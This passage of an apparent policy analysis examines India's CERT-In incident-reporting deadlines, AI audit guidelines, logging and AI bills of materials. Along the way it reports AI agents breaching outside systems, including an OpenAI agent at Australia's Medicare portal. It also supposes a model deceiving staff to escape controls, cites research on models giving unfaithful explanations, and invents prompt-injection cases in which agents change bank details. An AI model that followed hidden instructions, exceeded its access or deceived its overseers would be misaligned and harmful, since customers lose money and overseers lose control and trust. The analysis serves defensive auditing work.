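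The government kept the six-hour limit. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, said that "Rapid & Mandatory reporting of incidents is a must", in a statement published by the news site Keekli. He argued that the earlier rules were about 11 years old and that both criminals and states now threatened the internet. The government also denied that it had failed to consult, saying it had discussed a draft with industry in March 2022.

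It did soften the Directions at the edges:

- Organisations could send incomplete first reports and needed to rush only the more serious incidents.
- They could keep logs abroad if they could still produce them for CERT-In within a reasonable time.
- CERT-In would use its penalties "reasonably", when an organisation had deliberately failed to comply.
- Micro, small and medium enterprises had until 25 September 2022 to comply, three months longer than large companies.

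BSA thanked the government for the clarifications but sensibly asked for them to be included in the text of the Directions. CERT-In describes the FAQ as "not a legal document" and says it may change, so a company that relies on the severity criteria has a good argument but no guarantee. The same uncertainty now affects AI incidents, because the press reports do not mention whether the November guidelines keep the 2022 concessions.

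### How the deadline compares with others

The six-hour deadline is much shorter than the 15 days in California's AI law, but the two laws cover different events and require different companies to report. The table compares the time allowed for a first report.

| Rule | Incidents covered | First report due | Start of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-In, 2022 Directions | 20 listed types of cyber incident, in every sector | 6 hours | Noticing the incident or hearing of it |
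| Reserve Bank of India | Unusual cyber incidents at banks, including failed attacks | 2–6 hours | Detection |
| SEBI (Indian securities regulator) | Cyber attacks and breaches at the firms it regulates | 6 hours | Noticing the incident or hearing of it |
| IRDAI (Indian insurance regulator) | Cyber incidents at insurers | 6 hours | Noticing the incident |
| India's data protection rules, due to apply from 2027 | Personal data breaches | Without delay, with details in 72 hours | Awareness of the breach |
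| EU, NIS2 Directive | Significant incidents in sectors such as energy, health and transport | 24 hours, with a fuller report in 72 hours | Awareness of the significant incident |
| EU, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Major technology incidents at financial firms | 4 hours, and normally no later than 24 hours after awareness | Classifying the incident as major |
| EU, AI Act | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI, such as deaths or serious damage to health | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Awareness of the serious incident |
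| US, Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, and ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Reasonable belief that the incident occurred; making the payment |
| California, frontier AI law (SB 53) | Critical safety incidents involving the most capable AI models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Discovery |
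| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents involving the most capable AI models | 72 hours | Determining that an incident occurred |

The US federal deadlines start only when a final rule from CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency, takes effect. The AI Act's reporting duty will have little practical effect until the EU's delayed rules for high-risk systems begin. In India, operators of computer systems the government has designated as critical must also report to the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre within six hours, as Narayanan and colleagues explain.

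When the clock starts can matter as much as the number of hours allowed. CERT-In's six hours may start at the first suspicion of an incident. DORA's four hours start only after a European bank has had time to judge whether the incident is major. Under CIRCIA, an American power company would not start counting until it reasonably believed that a substantial incident had happened, which could be a day after the first alert. The Indian and American rules therefore probably differ by more than the 66 hours between their deadlines.

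CERT-In's six-hour limit is no longer as unusual as the industry claimed in 2022, at least compared with financial rules, but it covers a wider range of organisations and incidents. The EU reserves its fastest deadline for major incidents at financial firms, while CERT-In's limit applies even to a data leak at a small Indian design studio.

Unlike CERT-In's rule, the California and New York AI laws require developers of the most powerful models to report events that could point to a catastrophe. The insurer's leak of 1,200 medical files would fall outside both laws because the insurer developed no such model and nobody died. An AI developer that caught its model deceiving staff to escape their controls might have to report this to California, but probably not to CERT-In if the model had touched no Indian system. CERT-In's rule covers breached computers, so it is of limited use for learning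 about dangerous behaviour that has not yet led to a breach.

### What CERT-In's incident counts show

CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million incidents in 2025, according to PIB's *CERT-In* (2026). It also issued 1,530 alerts, 390 notes on vulnerabilities and 65 advisories. Government figures for earlier years show a steep rise:

| Year | Incidents handled (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.40 |
| 2022 | 1.39 |
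| 2023 | 1.59 |
| 2024 | 2.04 |
| 2025 | 2.94 |

The 2025 total averages about 8,000 incidents a day, far more than analysts could investigate individually. Many are probably not attacks reported by victims. CERT-In also monitors Indian networks and sends many notices about infected devices. In its 2022 annual report, "vulnerable services" (systems exposed to the internet with a known weakness) made up more than half of the total. An exposed database counts as one incident even if nobody has accessed it, the same as a ransomware attack on a hospital.

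The 44% rise in recorded incidents between 2024 and 2025 could reflect more attacks, better detection by CERT-In or more reports from companies. It is unclear which, because PIB does not break down the total by type of incident or by who found it. PIB also gives no figure for AI incidents, although they have had their own item on CERT-In's list of reportable incidents since 2022.

The figures also do not show whether the Directions worked. The six-hour limit took effect in the middle of 2022, and the total for that year was slightly lower than for 2021, but automated detections could have hidden a large increase in reports from companies. CERT-In has not published how many reports arrive within six hours. Linklaters predicted in 2022 that companies would frequently miss the deadline, and there are still no public data to test this.

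The median time between detecting an incident and reporting it would be a useful measure, with separate figures for large and small organisations. CERT-In could calculate it from reports it already holds, since organisations state when they detected the incident.

### Slow detection and the Medicare breach

Intruders usually go unnoticed for far longer than six hours. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, found in *M-Trends 2025* that attackers in the cases it investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days. In 57% of cases, the victim first heard about the intrusion from someone outside the organisation. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* gives an average of 181 days to identify a breach. The figures are not directly comparable, because the companies studied different victims and a few very long intrusions raise an average much more than a median. Neither sample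 includes breaches that nobody found.

A victim that took 11 days to detect a break-in, Mandiant's median, and then used its full six hours would report it after 11 days and 6 hours. Under a 72-hour limit, it would report after 14 days. The six-hour limit would bring the report forward by less than three days, and the intruder may have taken everything of value before even the earlier report. Detecting the break-in sooner would help this victim much more.

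For other organisations, a three-day delay in reporting can still matter. Attackers often use the same method against many targets, and the criminal campaign that CERT-In described in October did its damage within hours. A warning on Monday could protect a company that the attackers planned to hit on Wednesday. But faster reporting helps little if CERT-In then takes two weeks to issue a warning, and it has published no figures on how long that step takes either.

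The October incidents involving AI companies' agents are an extreme case of slow detection. Deccan Chronicle reported that none of the victims noticed the access. Business Standard wrote only that "most" of the targeted companies were unaware, perhaps because it also counted the victims of criminals. On either account, the six-hour rule did little to reveal these intrusions.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of at least two months was hundreds of times as long as CERT-In's six-hour limit.

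A six-hour rule like India's might not have shortened the delay. If the people running the portal did not notice the agent, they had nothing to report. OpenAI could have found out more easily, since a developer can search its own records of what an agent did. The rule's effect would then depend on when OpenAI discovered the breach and whether the rule applied to a foreign developer. If OpenAI found out in June and had to report, the government would have heard within hours. If it found out only in September, the deadline would have made almost no difference, and a duty to review agents' records regularly would have helped more.

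The Medicare breach strengthens the case for giving AI developers, as well as victims, a clear duty to report. CERT-In's FAQ already requires whoever notices an incident to report it. A short clarification that this includes a developer whose agent enters someone else's system would be more useful than shortening the deadline for victims. Developers might look less carefully for incidents if each discovery created a legal problem, so the clarification would work best alongside a duty to look for them.

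### What happens to a report, and who can read it

According to Narayanan and colleagues, CERT-In gives each report a tracking number, and the reporting organisation sends updates as it learns more. Operators of designated critical systems generally must also prepare a report on the root cause and the repairs, and sometimes need an outside audit to confirm that the repairs worked. Specialised teams for finance and electricity help with incidents in those sectors.

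Under the FAQ, only an officer at or above the rank of deputy secretary can request logs. CERT-In also says there that it asks for information case by case and does not want a permanent feed of users' data. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2025* (2025), a legal guide, describes CERT-In's approach as "collaborative" and "non-punitive". If companies believe that, they have less reason to hide an incident, though prosecution is still possible.

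The public sees very little of what organisations report to CERT-In. Under rule 13 of the 2013 rules that govern the agency, it generally may not identify an organisation that suffered or reported an incident without that organisation's written consent or a court order, though there are exceptions, such as for national security. In November 2023 the government also exempted CERT-In from the Right to Information Act, which lets citizens request documents from public bodies. Citizens can still request information about alleged corruption or human rights violations, but they have no right to see an ordinary incident report.

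Rule 13 helps explain why CERT-In named neither the victims nor the AI companies in its October advisory. The rule also protected the companies' identities because they had reported the incidents. Critics want CERT-In to name the companies, but that would require their consent, an exception or a change in the rule.

This secrecy may encourage victims to report, but people outside the organisation learn little. From 2027, the data protection law will require organisations to inform people affected by a personal data breach, which should help those whose records an AI agent has read. The law will not help companies check an AI supplier's history before buying.

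California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law, but from 2027 the state's emergency services office must publish an anonymised summary of them every year. In India, CeRAI, the responsible AI centre at IIT Madras, has proposed a much more open national database. CERT-In could start with a summary closer to California's, showing how many AI incidents were reported to it, what kinds of system they involved, who discovered them and how long they had gone unnoticed. Rule 13 would not prevent CERT-In from publishing these figures if it grouped them so that they identified nobody.

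## How the audits are meant to work and what audits can find

An audit is supposed to find a weakness before it causes a reportable incident. CERT-In set out the general procedure in its July 2025 audit guidelines, which cover all of an organisation's IT and list AI system audits as one of 26 types. CERT-In described an AI audit in one line, as an evaluation of security, ethical alignment, transparency, data integrity and resistance to manipulation, and expanded this into nine domains in November 2026.

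### From the inventory to the re-test

Under the 2025 guidelines, the organisation derives the audit's scope from an up-to-date inventory of its hardware and software, including test and development systems. If an AI system is missing from the inventory, the auditors will probably never look at it. AI systems are easier to miss than servers because they are often introduced without notice through browsers and ordinary software. Auditors can look for missing systems by comparing the inventory with invoices and network traffic.

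The organisation sets the scope in consultation with the auditor, and normally can't delegate either this job or the choice of auditor. CERT-In also includes its own guidelines and directions in the scope of every audit "by default". On a plain reading, a company that orders only its usual yearly audit in 2027 should have its AI systems checked against the November guidelines too.

To help clients choose, CERT-In publishes a profile of each empanelled firm, listing its staff's skills, its tools and the audits it carried out in the past 12 months. The client should interview the people who will do the work and turn away freelancers and interns. CERT-In considers it a conflict of interest for a firm to audit controls that it installed or will have to repair, so a consultancy that built a bank's chatbot should not audit it.

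Only a few key staff should know about the audit during the tests, so that the organisation doesn't tighten its security just for it. CERT-In discourages auditors from relying on automated tools alone, and it does not accept short lists of common flaws as a standard. For an AI system, the technical tests would include prompt injection, attempts to extract training data, and a check of everything the system's passwords allow it to do. Auditors who discover an actual breach should tell the client and CERT-In immediately.

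Auditors grade ordinary software flaws by severity and by how likely attackers are to exploit them. They must also match each finding to two public catalogues, one of types of weakness and one of known flaws in particular products. This works for an outdated server, but not for a chatbot that treats Tamil speakers worse than English speakers. Catalogues of software flaws do not list that kind of unfairness, and the severity formula measures only damage to a computer system. Auditors will need another scale for such findings, and the press reports on the November guidelines do not mention one.

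Auditors report critical and high-severity flaws as soon as they find them and suggest a deadline for each repair, but the client makes the repairs. If the client decides to leave a flaw unrepaired, its head must authorise the decision. This rule suits AI systems well because some of their weaknesses, including prompt injection, cannot be fully fixed, and someone senior should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

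The auditors then test again and issue the final report only after checking the repairs on the live system. The certificate records the software's version and its hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. A bank that rents a language model can't provide a hash for it, and the supplier may update the model a week after the audit. CERT-In requires an audit at least once a year and another for each major change, such as a technology migration. Replacing the model behind an agent that can move money ought to count as a major change, but CERT-In did not address that case in 2025.

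Auditors are not supposed to assess an application built without any secure design practices, and should inform the client in writing, with a copy to CERT-In. This rule stops companies from using an audit as a substitute for careful design, but it could also leave their most dangerous systems untested.

The November guidelines make audits vary with the system's risk tier and require auditors to look well beyond security. Press reports do not specify how often each tier needs an audit, but the yearly audit presumably remains the minimum.

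### The nine domains

Business Standard names six of the nine domains, if data quality and privacy count as one. The other three may come from CERT-In's description of effective assurance, which also mentions technical testing, human oversight, incident response and third-party assurance.

The press reports do not describe the tests for each domain. The table shows what an auditor could reasonably examine and why some common kinds of evidence are weak.

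| Domain | What an auditor would examine | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Who approved the system and who can switch it off | Signed approvals; the record of a shutdown drill | A policy that mentions an AI committee |
| Data lifecycle | Where data come from, where copies go and when staff delete them | A sample of records that the auditor traced from collection to deletion | A diagram of how data should flow |
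| Data quality and privacy | Errors, gaps and personal data the system does not need | Error rates in a random sample; failed attempts to retrieve another person's data | A supplier's promise |
| Model risk management | How the model fails, in ordinary use and under attack | Tests that the auditor can repeat; a list of known failures | The developer's benchmark scores |
| Bias and fairness | Differences in results between groups of people | Results by sex, language and region, with sample sizes | A statement that the model never sees caste or religion |
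| Explainability | Whether staff can reconstruct and justify a decision | Reasons that match the records of past decisions | An explanation that the model wrote afterwards |

A model that never sees an applicant's caste or religion can still discriminate, because a surname or a postcode often reveals both.

A model's own explanations can mislead an auditor. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave two models sample questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and gave plausible reasons that almost never mentioned the pattern. When the user suggested a wrong answer in a separate test without sample questions, one model's accuracy across 13 kinds of task fell by 36%. Those models are now old, but the experiment shows why auditors should change the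 input and see whether the decision changes, instead of asking the system for its reasons.

### A bank's agent in three domains

In this invented example, three auditors examine a bank's customer-service agent that runs on a rented language model. The agent answers questions, waives small late fees and updates customers' contact details.

To check data privacy, the auditors open two test accounts. Logged in as one customer, they ask about the other in 200 different ways, and the agent reveals nothing. The bank's access control is better evidence than these tests. Its database checks who is logged in before releasing a record, so even if someone tricks the agent, it has nothing to reveal. The most serious privacy problem has little to do with AI. When the auditors trace 50 real chats through the bank's systems, they discover that a developer once copied 30,000 chats, with account numbers,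 into a test database that half the IT department can open.

To test model risk, the auditors upload 500 documents containing hidden instructions. Twelve of them work, and in three cases the agent changes the phone number on a customer's account. A thief who controls the new number can receive the customer's one-time passwords. The bank now requires confirmation from the old number before any change, and the auditors try 300 new documents, none of which work.

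That result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove the agent is safe. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level (the rule of thumb is three divided by the number of attempts). An attacker who can try a thousand times might get through, and the estimate applies only to attacks like those the auditors tried.

An auditor who tested only whether the agent could send money would have missed the phone number. CERT-In described a similar weakness in an advisory of 20 November 2026. Attackers had altered business records that determine payments, then let the normal payment process run on the altered records. CERT-In warned that a transaction can pass the usual checks even when someone has changed the records it relies on without permission.

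To test fairness, the auditors write 1,000 requests to waive a late fee and submit each one in English and in Tamil. The agent waives the fee 620 times in English and 465 times in Tamil. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.75, and with samples this large the gap is very unlikely to be chance. The agent turns out to be losing part of the customer's explanation in translation. After the repair, the auditors submit 1,000 new pairs, and the agent waives the fee 612 times in English and 594 times in Tamil, a ratio of 0.97. A conventional security test would have missed the problem because no attack was involved.

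### The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps

The Cloud Security Alliance, an international industry body, published a more detailed set of AI audit procedures in June 2026. The procedures divide the work by each organisation's role. The bank in the example would mainly use the *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers*. The bank's auditors would check that the audit schedule reflects the risk of each use of AI, and that the bank has looked into the companies supplying its models and applications.

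A company that builds the agent for the bank would come under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers*. The auditor checks whether the company audits its AI components with each release and whether those audits cover the system's input and output checks. The auditor also tracks each problem from discovery to verified repair. The Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* apply to the model's developer and cover training, validation, deployment and updates. The auditor also checks whether the developer decides how often and how deeply to audit the model based on its risk.

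Both CERT-In and the alliance want riskier systems to get more thorough audits. The alliance's method puts each question to the organisation that can answer it, which is its main advantage. A bank can show how it supervises an agent, but it usually doesn't know what data a foreign developer used to train the model. If CERT-In's auditors ask the bank about the training data, it will probably give them the developer's marketing material.

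The alliance's division of roles does not require a developer to cooperate. If a developer does not cooperate, the alliance's auditors can review outside certificates, such as a certificate for ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Such a certificate shows that the developer has a working management process, but not that the model resists the attacks a bank should worry about.

The alliance's steps for planning and managing audits also rely heavily on documents, so a company with a vulnerable agent could satisfy many of them through good paperwork. CERT-In insists on manual testing, which is better in this respect, but it could benefit from copying the alliance's numbered steps. Without them, two auditors might issue the same certificate after one tested explainability by reading a policy and the other by reconstructing 100 decisions.

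### What New York's audit law achieved

New York City's Local Law 144 on hiring tools is probably the best-studied law of its kind. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and divides each rate by the highest one, as in the bank example. The employer publishes the ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

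Few employers published anything, as Wright and colleagues found when 155 student investigators searched for the required documents as a job applicant might.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) looked for the reasons in *Auditing Work*, based on 16 interviews with auditors and other people who worked with the law. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. The city had not clearly defined which tools the law covered or who counted as an independent auditor, so employers, software suppliers and auditors settled these questions. Auditors also had trouble getting the data they needed. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common each problem was, but they explain much of what the student investigators saw.

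*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), a report by the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, examined the city's enforcement of the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies. The department relied mostly on complaints but had received only two. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right office.

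Unlike the city, CERT-In doesn't have to wait for complaints, because empanelled firms must send it information about every audit within five days of finishing. It can also join an audit team to check the quality of the work, and put a firm on a watch list or suspend it for missing vulnerabilities. But these measures only cover audits that take place. CERT-In would also need a list of organisations that have high-risk systems and never ordered an audit, and nothing in the 2025 procedure provides one.

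These studies show that the law was poorly designed and enforced. They don't show that AI audits are useless, because none of them measured whether hiring became fairer. Some evidence suggests that audits can improve AI products. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini retested three companies' face analysis software after an earlier audit had publicly named the companies. The software's error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Software from two competitors that the first audit had not covered had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group.

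With only five companies, the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the audit. That audit was also public and done by outsiders the companies had not hired. CERT-In's audits will be confidential, so they won't cause the public embarrassment that probably helped there. The pressure on clients to fix problems will have to come from the auditor's return to check or from a regulator's request.

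### Independence and access

To protect auditors' independence, CERT-In says their fees should not depend on whether the findings are favourable or whether they approve the repairs, and it asks them to report any pressure from clients. But the client still chooses and pays the auditor, and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests that this arrangement by itself makes reports less truthful. For critical AI systems, CERT-In could assign auditors at random from a list of qualified firms.

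Auditors also need enough access to find the problems. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that sending questions to a model and reading the answers is not enough. An auditor who can examine the model's internal calculations can construct stronger attacks. Training records, code and the developer's own test results help the auditor decide where to look. A bank that rents a model over the internet can give its auditor the bank's own code, but none of this information about the model.

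An existing CERT-In rule could make this limit visible. If auditors can't reach something within the agreed scope, they must name it in the report, give the reason and tell CERT-In. If the rule were applied strictly to AI, nearly every audit of a rented system would include a note about the underlying model. Those notes would show CERT-In which developers Indian organisations depend on most, and it could ask those developers for access on everyone's behalf.

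*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of the leading AI developers. The lowest is a short audit with limited access, and the highest is continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. Indian audit certificates could state a similar level, so that customers would know whether the auditor had spent three days testing the system through a chat window or two months examining its code.

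### Whether India has enough auditors

CERT-In had 231 empanelled audit organisations in January 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau. That figure covers every kind of security audit, so it does not show how many firms can audit AI. CERT-In could probably work this out from the profiles it publishes, which record the kinds of audit each firm has done.

Auditors with AI experience are likely to be scarce. The government's new certification programme, which *India's Cybersecurity Measures Against AI Threats* identifies as the CSPAI, should help auditors deal with attacks on AI systems, but a short course is less likely to teach a network tester to judge whether a credit model is fair.

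Suppose 5,000 Indian organisations each have four AI systems that need an outside audit every year, and each audit takes three people two weeks. The 20,000 audits would take 120,000 person-weeks, or about 2,700 full-time auditors working 44 weeks a year. Each of the 231 firms would need about 12 extra auditors, which is difficult but possible. If only 50 firms can do the work, each would need about 55. These assumptions are guesses, and demand would be much lower if most organisations put their systems in the lower tiers.

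The National Stock Exchange (NSE) already advises brokers to check how large an audit firm's team is and how many other brokers it serves before hiring it, out of concern that a busy firm will not give each audit enough time. A sudden rise in demand for AI audits would make this worse, and the easiest way for a firm to save time would be to replace tests with a questionnaire.

CERT-In could reduce the risk by starting with critical systems and adding the high tier a year later. It could also let banks that use the same agent from the same supplier share one technical audit, with a shorter check of each bank's own settings.

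### Whether a security agency should audit fairness

Some of the nine domains are well outside CERT-In's usual work. The legal objection is that its functions under the Information Technology Act concern cyber security. The practical objection is that CERT-In's 2025 list of the competencies auditors must have does not include statistics or discrimination law. The list covers security technologies, processes, controls and trends, as well as fact collection and reporting.

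Fairness also has several definitions, and a system often can't meet all of them at once. Suppose a bank's model flags loan applicants who are likely to default. In group A, 100 of 1,000 applicants would default, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 would. The model flags 70% of the defaulters in each group, and half of the people it flags in each group would default. By these two measures, it treats the groups equally.

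But the model wrongly flags 70 of the 900 reliable borrowers in group A, or 7.8%, and 140 of the 800 in group B, or 17.5%. A reliable borrower in group B is therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly refused. If the groups' default rates differ, no adjustment can make all three measures equal unless the model is perfect or useless. Someone has to decide which measure matters most, and a security expert has no special authority to make that choice.

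Unfair or inexplicable decisions are also risks to the organisation. A bank with a biased model can lose customers, be successfully sued and lose its regulator's confidence. Fairness and explainability also matter for security. If an attacker tampers with training data so that a model approves loans from certain addresses, a fairness test might reveal the pattern. And if nobody can reconstruct why an agent sent out a file, investigators can't tell whether it was an attack or a mistake.

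This reply justifies the explainability domain better than the fairness domain, because investigators need explainable systems after almost any incident, while most bias has nothing to do with attackers. It also treats bias as a risk to the company. A bias that costs the bank nothing, because the people it refuses never find out, is a small risk to the bank even though it seriously harms those people.

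This role predates the November guidelines, since CERT-In's 2025 definition of an AI audit already included ethical alignment and transparency. Other bodies could share the work. The IT ministry's 2025 committee recommended an AI Governance Group, an expert committee on technology and policy, and an AI Safety Institute, according to PIB. The Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), India's national auditor, could audit government systems, and its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy Framework* has a chapter on auditing AI. But the framework defines AI as a system that follows "a predetermined set of rules", which fits poorly with models that learn from data, so the CAG would need to update its approach first.

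The most workable division of work would let each regulator choose the fairness measures for its own industry, with advice from these bodies. The Reserve Bank could, for example, require lenders to compare how often their models wrongly refuse reliable borrowers in different groups. An empanelled auditor would then check that the lender had run the test on real data, reported the result correctly and dealt with any large gap. Security auditors are used to checking that kind of evidence, and they would not have to decide what fairness means.

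## Logs, traceability and continuous monitoring

A supplier can change a model, or an attacker can find a way in, during the months between yearly audits. To cover this gap, CERT-In asks organisations to keep logs, synchronise clocks, make changes traceable, monitor their AI systems and have people oversee them. Logs and traceable records help investigators work out what went wrong, while monitoring and oversight are meant to catch problems early enough to limit the damage.

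### Old duties and new ones

CERT-In's rules on logs and clocks date from its 2022 Directions, which ordered organisations to log activity on all their IT systems and keep the logs for a rolling 180 days. AI systems run on ordinary IT systems, so the order has covered them from the start. Companies must therefore keep these logs even if they skip the audit, although Business Standard describes the November log requirement as applying to enterprises "conducting AI security audits".

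The Directions require organisations to set their clocks from servers at two government bodies, the National Informatics Centre and the National Physical Laboratory, or from servers traceable to them. A company with systems in several countries may use another accurate source if it doesn't deviate from the official time. The law firm Nishith Desai Associates argued in *Technology Law Analysis* that a slight difference should be acceptable if the company keeps a reliable record of it. This is sensible, since an investigator can correct for a known error.

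In *Rebuilding Trust*, a report for the Internet Society, Singh (2022) called the clock rule overbroad and warned that it and the logging rule could make the internet less useful to Indians. The criticism seems stronger for logs, because recording everything on every system costs money and makes the useful entries harder to find. According to CERT-In's FAQ, what an organisation logs can depend on its sector, but it should record both successful and unsuccessful events (Khaitan & Co, 2022). Successful events matter a great deal for AI agents. The agents in the October 2026 incidents used working passwords, so a log of only failed logins might not have shown their activity.

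The new requirement is traceability. According to Business Standard, companies must ensure that training data, configurations, prompts and system changes can be "traced and independently verified throughout the AI lifecycle". "Prompts" could mean the standing instructions that a developer gives a system, which may fill a few pages and change once a month, or it could include everything that users type and every document the system reads, which is far more text and much more private. Developers control most of the other items on the list, which favours the first meaning, but investigators would often need records of what users typed and what the system read.

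### Reconstructing a stolen payment

In this invented case, a wholesaler uses an AI agent to read suppliers' invoices and prepare payments. The agent works through the company's finance software, which employees also use, and the software stores suppliers' bank details in a database. On 14 January 2027 the company pays 18 lakh (1.8 million) rupees to a thief's account. Investigators combine three logs:

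| Correct time | Log | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 11:02:05 | Model | An invoice arrives with hidden text giving a new bank account for the supplier |
| 11:02:09 | Model | The agent asks the finance software to change the account |
| 11:02:10 | Finance software | The software accepts the agent's request |
| 11:02:11 | Database | The user "finance-app" changes the account number |
| 11:04:30 | Finance software | Kavita, an accountant, opens the supplier's record to look up a phone number |
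| 11:06:00 | Finance software | The software pays the new account |

None of the logs is enough by itself. The database log shows what changed, but it lists both the agent and the staff as "finance-app". The finance software's log shows that the agent made the request, and only the model's log shows why.

If the database's clock runs three minutes fast, the change appears at 11:05:11, 41 seconds after Kavita opened the record, and she becomes the obvious suspect. If the clock runs three minutes slow, the change appears at 10:59:11, before the invoice arrived, so the agent seems not to have been responsible. Synchronised clocks prevent both mistakes. A shared request number, passed from the model to the software and the database, would be even better because it would link the entries even if the clocks were wrong.

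If the wholesaler hadn't kept the invoice and the agent's other input, it would know that the agent asked for the change but not whether the agent had followed hidden text, obeyed an employee or made a mistake. Each cause needs a different fix. The wholesaler also couldn't search other invoices for the same text, so it might miss a second theft.

Finally, the record of system changes shows that on 9 January an engineer switched off a setting that required an employee to confirm any new bank details, because it was delaying payments. The company can store a hash of each version of the settings somewhere the engineer can't edit. An auditor can then recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody has altered the file since. The same method works for training data, though it can only prove that the data are unchanged, not that they were accurate or lawfully collected.

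All this depends on someone discovering the theft in time. The wholesaler may delete the entries of 14 January in mid-July, leaving an investigator who starts in August with little evidence. IBM found that organisations take an average of 181 days to identify a breach, one day longer than CERT-In's 180-day retention period. The EU's AI Act sets a similar minimum of six months for high-risk AI systems. A longer period would make sense for critical systems, and any organisation should stop deleting relevant logs as soon as it suspects an incident.

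### The AI bill of materials

Logs record what a system did, but investigators also need to know what it was made of. CERT-In's *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM and HBOM* (2025) recommend a separate list for this, the AI bill of materials. It works like the list of ingredients on packaged food. CERT-In specifies 19 minimum elements, including the model's name, version and developer, the software it needs, its training data, its performance and its energy use. The wholesaler's list might include these entries:

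| Element | Entry for the payment agent |
|---|---|
| Model version | Release of 3 December 2026 |
| Software dependencies | 61 components, including one that opens PDF files |
| Data sets | 9,000 of the company's old invoices, used for extra training; the developer does not disclose the original data |
| Intended usage | Reading invoices and preparing payments |
| Out-of-scope usage | Changing bank details without an employee's confirmation |
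| Vulnerabilities | May follow instructions hidden in documents |

If someone discovers a flaw in the PDF component, the company can search its lists and find every affected AI system within minutes. CERT-In also wants suppliers to government bodies to publish a short notice saying whether their product is affected, unaffected, fixed or still under investigation. The list also helps in an audit. An auditor who compared the out-of-scope entry with the agent's actual permissions after 9 January would have seen that the agent could act outside its scope.

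The list of minimum elements has no field for prompts or records of what the system did, so it can't replace logs. CERT-In does advise including configuration settings and keeping a history of model versions, retraining and other modifications. The history matters because a list that describes only the current model is little help in investigating what an older version did.

CERT-In writes that AI suppliers to government, public sector and essential services organisations "must" provide the list, but *CERT-In’s New BOM Guidelines* (AZB & Partners, 2025) describes the framework as voluntary and not legally binding. CERT-In also recommends that public bodies require the list whenever they buy AI.

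This would be easier for foreign suppliers if countries used common fields, because suppliers would not have to prepare a different list for each country. In May 2026, the G7 (2026) published guidance on the minimum elements of such a list for AI. CERT-In also helped produce CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which sets out what a list for software should contain.

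### Models whose training data nobody will show

The entry on data is the hardest part of the wholesaler's list to complete, because a company can't trace training data that the model's developer keeps private.

CERT-In's technical guidelines partly address missing component lists for ordinary software. In their example, a contractor builds an application for a government body from other companies' components. Two of those companies provide no list of what their components contain, so the contractor writes the lists itself. This works when the contractor can inspect the component. For a rented AI model, the contractor could record its name, version and licence, but would have to leave most of the training data details blank.

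Under the IT ministry's 2025 guidelines, organisations are expected to check third-party datasets and ready-made models before using them, according to Narayanan and colleagues, but a small customer can rarely make a large developer answer its questions.

A workable rule would require each party to trace what it controls. The wholesaler can trace its 9,000 invoices, its instructions to the agent, the agent's permissions and the date of every change. It can ask the developer for a fixed model version and advance notice of updates. It can also give the agent the same 200 test invoices every week and investigate if the answers change. This could show that the model's behaviour had changed, but not what the developer trained it on. For critical systems, an organisation that can't get enough information about a model should consider using another one.

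### Personal data in the logs

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and families, and a full log keeps all of it. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act limits consent to the personal data necessary for a stated purpose, and generally requires companies to erase data they no longer need. Keeping every prompt for 180 days seems to contradict this principle of data minimisation.

The 2025 privacy rules complicate the objection, because they require companies to keep some data for longer than CERT-In requires. Rule 8(3), which Aparajitha's *Recommendations Regarding Rule 8(3) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* quotes in full, requires companies to keep personal data, traffic data and processing logs for at least one year. Companies must then erase this information unless another law requires them to keep it longer. The rule takes effect on 13 May 2027, according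 to Bar and Bench's *MeitY notifies final Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025*. From then on, a company that deletes its chatbot's logs after 180 days may satisfy CERT-In but still break the privacy rules.

The rule's scope is uncertain. It ties retention to purposes in a schedule about government demands for information. DSCI, an industry body, mentions purposes such as India's sovereignty and the security of the state in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company can't know in advance which records the government will ask for, so a cautious one will probably keep them all. Bar and Bench's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* points out that the draft's one-year requirement was narrower, applying only to data and logs needed to detect and investigate unauthorised access. That version would have been easier to reconcile with data minimisation and would still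 have served CERT-In's purpose.

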